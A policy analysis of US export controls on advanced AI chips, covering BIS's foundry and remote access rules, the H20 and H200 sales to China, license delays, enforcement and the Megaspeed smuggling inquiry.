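
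Kessler had told a House committee three days earlier that supplying such chips to a Chinese front company would violate US controls. He was right, but the factory's operator doesn't know that the customer is a front company. Warren complained that Kessler had not confirmed whether BIS was enforcing the worldwide requirement for these factories.

She also noticed that BIS had first uploaded an FAQ, posted on June 17, under a filename beginning with "fdd", the usual abbreviation for the foundry rule, and renamed it later. The FAQ answered only one question, about which products containing AI chips the May guidance covered, and did not mention foundries. The filename is consistent with a Politico report, cited in Warren's letter, that Commerce had dropped tighter guidance for chipmakers, but it is weak evidence by itself.

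The concern was bipartisan. John Moolenaar, the Republican chairman of the House Select Committee on China (2026), had welcomed the end of the Diffusion Rule, but on August 6 he asked Kessler to confirm that the foundry rule still applied. He described the problem more mildly, as an ambiguity. To his committee's knowledge, TSMC and other foundries had followed the rule throughout, and many companies already assumed that the license requirement still applied to them. Neither letter identified a chip that had reached China this way. Moolenaar's account suggests that the companies' caution had so far achieved much of what the missing requirement would have. That caution is not a reliable safeguard, because a less careful company could read the same press release and conclude that it needs no license.

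Moolenaar suggested that BIS either issue guidance like that of May 31, or properly repeal the Diffusion Rule and write a separate worldwide requirement for the factories.

### Renting instead of buying

BIS finally changed the regulations with *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), an interim final rule that took effect on November 19, 2026. McQue (2026) reported in *U.S. tightens controls on remote access to AI technology amid Nvidia fallout* that the rule came during scrutiny of Nvidia over Megaspeed, a Singapore data center company suspected of selling Chinese firms remote access to American chips.

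Remote access had been a gap in the controls from the start. Export controls apply to items that are sent somewhere, and chips in Malaysia don't move when a company in Shanghai rents time on them. BIS concluded in 2009 that providing computing power over a network was outside its regulations, and confirmed this in 2014, according to the law firm Wiley's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026). This was sensible when cloud customers were mostly running websites, but by 2026 it meant that a Chinese developer could legally train a model on chips it was not allowed to own.

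BIS kept part of its old position by placing the license requirement on the chips rather than on the renting of computing power. A seller now needs a license if it knows that chips are going to a data center, in any country, that will supply "significant" computing power to a company whose headquarters or ultimate parent is in Macau or a D:5 country. BIS judges applications case by case. If a data center takes on such customers after receiving its chips, the operator needs a license at that point.

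"Significant" means more than 12 million aggregate TPP. In H100s:

12,000,000 ÷ 15,824 ≈ 758 chips

That is less than half of what the Diffusion Rule would have let a Tier 2 company buy each year without a license. DeepSeek trained its December 2024 model on roughly 2,000 H800s, which total about 31.6 million TPP, so a data center abroad that rented DeepSeek a cluster of that size today would be far above the threshold.

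An operator can't avoid the limit by splitting one cluster between two buildings. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) explains that linked data centers, meaning sites networked to share work as one system, count together. A Chinese company might still rent 700 chips from each of several unconnected operators. It could not easily train one large model on them, because training needs constant communication between chips, but it could use them to run a finished model for its customers.

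BIS exempted commercial recommender systems, the software that picks products for shoppers or videos for social media users, because it judged that they don't pose the same threat. The exemption lets data centers keep some of their most ordinary Chinese business. It also gives customers a reason to describe other work as recommendation. The same chips can do both, so the exemption's effect depends heavily on how closely data center operators check what their customers run.

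The rule also requires licenses for shipments to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, where BIS sees "a higher-than-normal risk of diversion". The commerce secretary can add countries to the list. Companies with a US headquarters or a US parent are exempt as long as the seller files reports, which are monthly according to *US curbs China's remote access to AI chips in overseas data centres* (Stan, 2026). An American cloud company can therefore keep building in Malaysia without a license, while a Malaysian competitor has to apply for one. Commerce also threatened to impose import restrictions and further license requirements on countries that tolerate evasion.

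BIS gave chip factories fewer ways to overcome the presumption when the designer is in a country that needs a license for AI chips. The change covers Singapore and Malaysia, the two countries Warren named in her letter. It is narrower than the worldwide requirement Moolenaar suggested, and a front company registered in a country that doesn't need a license may still find the presumption easier to overcome.

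BIS repealed most of the Diffusion Rule, including the control on model weights. It kept the worldwide reach of the foreign direct product rule for advanced chips, along with an exception for chip manufacturing.

Under Kessler, BIS ended up requiring licenses for named countries, without country caps or tiers, whereas under Estevez it had wanted to require them worldwide. The new rule is stricter in one respect, because BIS now also asks who is using the chips. Under the Diffusion Rule it would mainly have controlled where they were. The drawback is that chips may move through a sixth country, which is the risk Biden officials had in mind when they made their rule worldwide.

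### First objections

Some of the early criticism concerned who had written the rule. BIS (2026) said in its press release that the Treasury and the National Security Council, the president's security staff, had written it and directed its release. Stan reported that a fellow at the Council on Foreign Relations said, "I have never seen a BIS rule that was not written by BIS." Because BIS did not write the rule, it is poor evidence of what Kessler himself wanted.

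In the text of the rule, BIS made assertions about the status of data centers that Chinese companies had already been using remotely. The law firm Morrison Foerster called these assertions "contestable". If BIS acted on them, operators that had relied on its 2009 and 2014 opinions might have to defend deals they had thought lawful.

South Korea's trade press worried about Samsung's contract chipmaking business and local packaging companies. *美, 동남아 우회 AI칩 '패스트트랙' 닫았다…韓 파운드리·후공정 악영향 우려* (이, 2026) reported that they had used the approved-packager route, which BIS has now sharply narrowed, to handle orders from designers in other countries quickly. China's Commerce Ministry threatened countermeasures on November 17, according to EconoTimes' *China Warns of Countermeasures Over U.S. Data-Center Chip Rule* (2026).

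BIS is taking comments until January 19, 2027. Data centers that were already supplying Chinese companies above the threshold have until February 17 to get a license.

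## Kessler and the sale of H20 and H200 chips to China

On April 9, 2025, three weeks after Kessler took office, BIS stopped Nvidia from selling the H20 to China without a license. Nvidia had designed the chip to fall just under the 2023 limits. BIS imposed the requirement in one of its private letters, which also covered any chip with similar memory or link speeds. The government said it was concerned that Chinese buyers would put the chips in a supercomputer. Nvidia warned investors that it could lose up to $5.5 billion on inventory and orders. A Commerce spokesperson said the department was carrying out the president's directive.

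In July President Trump reversed the decision. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, met him at the White House, and days later the company said the government had promised it licenses. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick justified the change on television by saying that the H20 was only Nvidia's fourth-best chip, that the sales were tied to a deal on Chinese rare-earth magnets, and that the United States wanted Chinese developers "addicted" to American technology. BIS began issuing the licenses in August, after Huang visited Trump again. Trump then announced that Nvidia would give the government 15 percent of its revenue from the sales, and said he had first asked for 20 percent.

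Kessler said little in public about either decision. On June 12, between the two, he told a House committee that Huawei would make at most 200,000 AI chips in 2025. Both sides of the debate have since cited that figure.

Nvidia sold few H20s in the end. Chinese regulators summoned Nvidia over alleged security flaws in the chip and discouraged companies from buying it, and H20 sales from August to October came to only about $50 million.

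On December 8, 2025, Trump announced that Nvidia could sell China the much faster H200, with 25 percent going to the US government. The same day, the Justice Department said it had broken up a network accused of smuggling at least $160 million worth of H100s and H200s. Kessler had to turn Trump's announcement into a regulation, which BIS released five weeks later.

### The January 2026 rule

The rule, published in the Federal Register (2026), replaced the presumption of denial with case-by-case review for some chips going to China and Macau. To qualify, a chip must have a TPP below 21,000 and memory bandwidth below 6,500 gigabytes a second, and it must have been on sale in the United States when BIS published the rule.

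| Chip | TPP | Memory speed (GB/s) | Case-by-case review possible? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nvidia H20 | about 2,368 | 4,000 | Yes |
| Nvidia H200 | about 15,824 | 4,800 | Yes |
| AMD MI325X | about 20,900 | 6,000 | Yes |
| Nvidia B200 | about 36,000 | 8,000 | No |

The H200 easily passes. Its TPP is more than three times the 2023 limit and nearly seven times that of the H20:

15,824 ÷ 4,800 ≈ 3.3

15,824 ÷ 2,368 ≈ 6.7

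AMD's MI325X falls just within the limits, and BIS named it as an example. BIS appears to have set the limits to fit two existing products, rather than by working out how much computing power in China would be dangerous.

To get case-by-case review, the seller must certify that its exports won't delay any American customer's order or take up factory capacity that would otherwise make similar or better chips for the United States. It must also certify that its shipments of a product to China and Macau won't exceed half of what it has shipped of that product to customers in the United States.

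The buyer must screen its customers to keep prohibited organizations from using the chips remotely. An independent US-headquartered laboratory must also conduct tests in the United States on a sample from each shipment, to confirm that the chips are no faster than the seller claims.

The testing requirement also helps the government collect its 25 percent. The new policy applies only to exports from the United States, and BIS kept the presumption of denial for chips shipped to China from anywhere else. TSMC makes the H200 in Taiwan, so the chips have to enter the United States first. There they incur a 25 percent tariff, which Trump ordered the day after BIS released the rule. The Constitution forbids taxes on exports, and the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 forbids fees for license applications. A tariff on imports formally avoids both prohibitions. The earlier 15 percent arrangement had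 no comparable legal basis.

Customer screening is the weakest of these conditions. Kendler argued in 2022 that exporters can't reliably tell harmless Chinese customers from military ones. The January rule relies on a Chinese company to make that distinction among its own customers, and American officials need Beijing's cooperation to inspect the company's data centers.

BIS also kept the presumption of denial for Chinese companies' subsidiaries outside China. It would therefore consider an H200 application for ByteDance in Beijing on its merits, but would normally deny one for ByteDance's data center in Singapore.

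### The case for selling and the case against

In the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Department of Commerce Revises License Review Policy for Semiconductors Exported to China* (2026), Kessler argued, "Export controls should evolve with changes in technology, while protecting national security." He said controlled sales of the H200 would strengthen the American technology ecosystem. The H200 was already a generation behind Nvidia's Blackwell chips, and a fixed limit will eventually cover products that are no longer advanced. Sales to China also bring American companies money for research and keep Chinese programmers using Nvidia's software instead of Huawei's.

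Matt Pottinger, deputy national security adviser in Trump's first term, told the House Foreign Affairs Committee on January 14 that the sales would speed up China's military modernization. The following week, the committee voted 42 to 2 for a bill by its Republican chairman, Brian Mast, that would let Congress block sales of advanced chips to China, much as it can block arms sales.

Kessler compared the H200 with the best American chip, and by that standard it was old. His critics applied Estevez's test, which was whether China could make an equally good product, and by that standard the H200 was still worth restricting. Huawei's best widely used chip was perhaps only a quarter slower, but China was further behind in quantity, going by Kessler's own estimate of 200,000 Huawei chips.

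That estimate also weakens the commercial argument. Huawei could sell nearly every AI chip it made, so H200 sales in 2026 would mostly have added to China's computing power rather than taken customers from Huawei. The argument would be stronger if Chinese factories were making millions of chips, because Nvidia would be competing for the same orders. Keeping programmers on Nvidia's software is a more plausible benefit, but it depends on China buying many of the chips for years.

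### Many approvals, few deliveries

By May 2026 Commerce had cleared about ten Chinese companies to buy the H200. On July 14 Kessler told the House Foreign Affairs Committee that shipments had begun but were "very few" (Reuters, via AsiaOne, *US official says Nvidia has begun shipping powerful H200 AI chips*, 2026). His statement included Hong Kong (Quaggin, *US says Nvidia’s H200 exports to China remain ‘trivial’ despite approvals*, 2026).

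Kessler gave Congress the list of applications confidentially. On November 19 Mast used a power in the 2018 act to publish it. Companies had asked to sell China 3.4 million AI chips, and BIS had approved more than 879,000, according to the House Foreign Affairs Committee's *Chairman Brian Mast Exercises Legislative Authority to Publicly Release AI Chip License* (2026). The number approved is more than four times Kessler's estimate of Huawei's output in 2025. If all the approved chips were as fast as an H200, it is more than seventeen times the ordinary cap that the Diffusion Rule would have set for Poland or India.

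The approvals covered December 2025 to May 2026. EconoTimes' *U.S. Records Show Approvals for More Than 879,000 AI Chips for China* (2026) listed many of the buyers. Nvidia could sell 75,000 chips each to Alibaba, ByteDance and Tencent, and AMD could sell another 75,000 each to subsidiaries of ByteDance and Tencent. 75,000 was probably a limit, since it recurs so often.

The committee objected that Alibaba and Tencent were on the Pentagon's list of Chinese military companies. The Pentagon added some of the approved buyers to that list only after BIS had licensed the sales, according to Inquisitr's *House panel details 879,868 approved Nvidia and AMD chips for China* (2026). The committee also said that Nvidia had asked to use possible smuggling fronts as intermediaries, which would be more serious if true.

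The records, dated May 11, marked all of these chips as approved but not shipped. In late August, after the first H200s had shipped, Nvidia still forecast no data center revenue from China, according to *Nvidia ships first H200 chips to China, but expects no data-centre revenue* (Stan, 2026). Nvidia then sold $2.4 billion of licensed chips there in the quarter ending October 25. On November 17 it said it had stopped shipping them and had no plans to resume, but did not explain why.

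Beijing had held back approval for large-scale imports because it wanted to reduce its dependence on American technology. AsiaOne's *Nvidia stops shipping US-approved AI chips to China* (2026), another Reuters story, reported that about 600,000 H200s were in storage in Hong Kong and that several large Chinese internet companies had each received about 10,000. The $2.4 billion would come to only $4,000 a chip for 600,000 chips, a small fraction of what an H200 costs. Either Nvidia's sales for that quarter must have excluded most of the chips in Hong Kong, or the estimate of 600,000 was too high.

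China's reluctance gives Kessler's side some support, since Beijing evidently sees dependence on Nvidia as a risk. But it also means the policy has not produced much dependence. In the critics' view, the small deliveries limited the damage, but BIS had approved far more chips, which Beijing held up.

### Slow licenses and fast ones

By contrast, most exporters complained that Kessler's bureau was holding up their licenses. Reuters reported in August 2025 that thousands of applications were stuck, and quoted an official who called the backlog the longest in more than thirty years. Exporters were waiting to sell ordinary controlled goods, such as sensors and sonar for Latin America. Experienced staff had left through buyouts and resignations, and Kessler had told those who remained to limit their contact with companies. Press accounts also said he reviewed applications personally.

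BIS handled about 38,000 applications in fiscal year 2023, or roughly 150 every working day. An under secretary can personally check the most sensitive ones, but if he checks many more, companies will wait months. In CBS News' *Inside Lutnick's Commerce Department, lack of action on alleged AI chip smuggling*, former officials described "chaos" and "micromanaging" under Lutnick too, so Kessler may not be responsible for all of the delay.

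H200 applications moved faster. The Information cited three people who said Kessler had pressed staff to speed them up (*U.S. Commerce Department Rushed to Clear Nvidia H200 Exports to China*). Two of the three said he had sometimes told staff to approve sales over other departments' objections (Stanciuc, 2026, *Nvidia H200 sales to China were fast-tracked by a top US official*).

Overruling another department isn't improper by itself, since the losing side can appeal. But more depended on Kessler because there was no confirmed assistant secretary to chair the appeal. If the account is right, he actively supported the H200 sales and did more than carry out the president's decision.

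Kessler has defended closer scrutiny by saying that licenses were "rubber-stamped" before Trump's return, even for sensitive technologies and companies on the Entity List. The evidence for this claim is mixed. BIS denied only about 2 percent of all applications in fiscal year 2023, but most exports go to countries that cause little concern. Estevez put the approval rate for China at about 67 percent in 2022.

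Kessler's claim about companies on the Entity List has stronger support. Between November 2020 and April 2021, BIS approved licenses worth about $61 billion for suppliers to Huawei and $42 billion for suppliers to SMIC. But this was before Estevez took office, and part of that period fell in Trump's first term.

### The Entity List and the affiliates rule

In September 2025, BIS made its most ambitious change to the Entity List, the affiliates rule. Any company at least half owned by listed companies would automatically face the same restrictions as its owners, so officials would no longer have to find and name each new subsidiary.

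China responded in October with broad controls on rare earths, which American manufacturers need for magnets and electronics. At the end of the month, Trump and President Xi Jinping agreed to a truce under which China suspended its new controls and BIS suspended the affiliates rule for a year from November 10, 2025. During that year, BIS went back to naming companies individually.

BIS then stopped adding Chinese companies to its export blacklist. At the July 2026 hearing, Gregory Meeks, the committee's senior Democrat, said it had added none since October, the longest gap in more than a decade. Kessler replied that it was important to enforce the existing list, but enforcement does not restrict companies that are not on it. Reuters had reported in June that Commerce was holding off on adding more than 100 companies that officials considered security risks, including DeepSeek and the memory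 chipmaker CXMT, to avoid angering Beijing.

Republicans were just as critical. Bill Huizenga criticized the May 31 guidance on Chinese subsidiaries abroad for letting those subsidiaries keep Blackwell chips they might have obtained through smuggling or loopholes. Kessler said companies without a license should report the violation themselves. Huizenga called his answers "a frickin' circle". Kessler also told the committee that the Diffusion Rule was not worth replacing, although he had promised a replacement in May 2025. He said more chip rules were coming, and the remote access rule followed in November.

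### Penalties and staff

Kessler's strongest claims are about enforcement. He said in *FY27 BIS Budget* (Kessler, 2026), his prepared testimony for the July hearing, that total penalties had risen from $16 million in 2024 to $324 million in 2025. He listed a $252 million settlement with Applied Materials over chipmaking equipment and a $95 million penalty on Cadence Design Systems over chip design software. He also said that BIS agents had helped indict three people accused of diverting billions of dollars' worth of AI servers through Southeast Asia.

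The increase looks less dramatic compared with 2023, when BIS under Estevez fined the disk-drive maker Seagate $300 million for selling to Huawei. That makes 2024 an unusually low starting point. Large cases also take years, and agents had begun investigating both Applied Materials and Cadence before Kessler arrived, though he can fairly take credit for finishing those cases.

Kessler also told Congress that his agents had more cases and leads than they could handle. Estevez had made a similar complaint, that the bureau's budget had been flat since 2010 while its work grew. The administration asked to raise the enforcement budget from $122 million to $301 million, positions from 299 to 669, and officials stationed abroad from 25 to 65. The $301 million is about an eighth of what Nvidia earned from licensed sales to China in one quarter.

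### Smuggling and the Megaspeed case

Nobody knows how many chips reach China illegally. In 2025, researchers at CNAS estimated that smugglers moved between 10,000 and several hundred thousand into China in 2024, with a middle estimate of 140,000.

Nanos, Patel and Sherman (2026) gave a much higher total in *No Red Flags*, an analysis from the chip research firm SemiAnalysis. They calculated that restricted Nvidia chips drawing more than 1.5 gigawatts of power had ended up in China. At 1.5 to 2 kilowatts per chip, including cooling and other equipment, that would be roughly 750,000 to a million chips.

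Part of their evidence comes from customs records. China reports 75 times more server imports from Taiwan, by value, than Taiwan reports sending there. Taiwan records where a shipment goes first, while China records where the goods were made, so a Taiwanese server that passes through Malaysia counts as trade between Taiwan and China only in China's figures. The same customs category includes ordinary servers, which are legal to sell, but the servers arriving through Malaysia and Indonesia cost $350,000 to $450,000 each on average, which suggests that many contain AI chips. The firm put the value of this trade at about $11 billion or more in 2026.

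SemiAnalysis sells this kind of data, and average prices can't show which chips the servers contained. Still, the prices are hard to explain with ordinary servers alone. If the true figure is even half the estimate, far more American computing power has reached China by bypassing the controls than through Kessler's H200 licenses.

The most damaging accusation against Kessler concerns the handling of a smuggling inquiry. Commerce investigators began examining Megaspeed, a Singapore data center company, in 2024. In August 2025 Nvidia's general counsel contacted them and cited Kessler's permission, according to a New York Times account summarized in Public Trust Tracker's *Commerce Department's Megaspeed export-control inquiry and its transfer to the Justice Department* (2026). The Justice Department later requested the case and took it over.

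Most of this account comes from unnamed officials, and Commerce says it acted "strictly by the book". Justice is now leading a criminal investigation, according to EconoTimes' *U.S. Justice Department Leads Criminal Probe Into Megaspeed Chip Sales* (2026), and no charges were public by December 1. The transfer to Justice is weak evidence of a cover-up, because only the Justice Department can bring criminal charges. The lawyer's contact with investigators is more troubling, because if Kessler allowed it, the head of the bureau let a company with a large stake in the case approach the people investigating it.

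On December 2 Mast accused Kessler of doing everything he could to help Nvidia get around the controls, and of ignoring reports of smuggling. Commerce replied that Kessler had made export controls "stronger than ever before" and that Lutnick had full confidence in him, according to Raw Story's *GOP leader calls out Trump official as 'the one that's guilty'* (2026). Lutnick had backed out of a Senate Banking Committee hearing on the chip sales, but he agreed to testify on December 17 after the committee's Republican chairman, Tim Scott, threatened to compel him, as *US Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick to Testify on Nvidia Chip Exports* (2026) reported.
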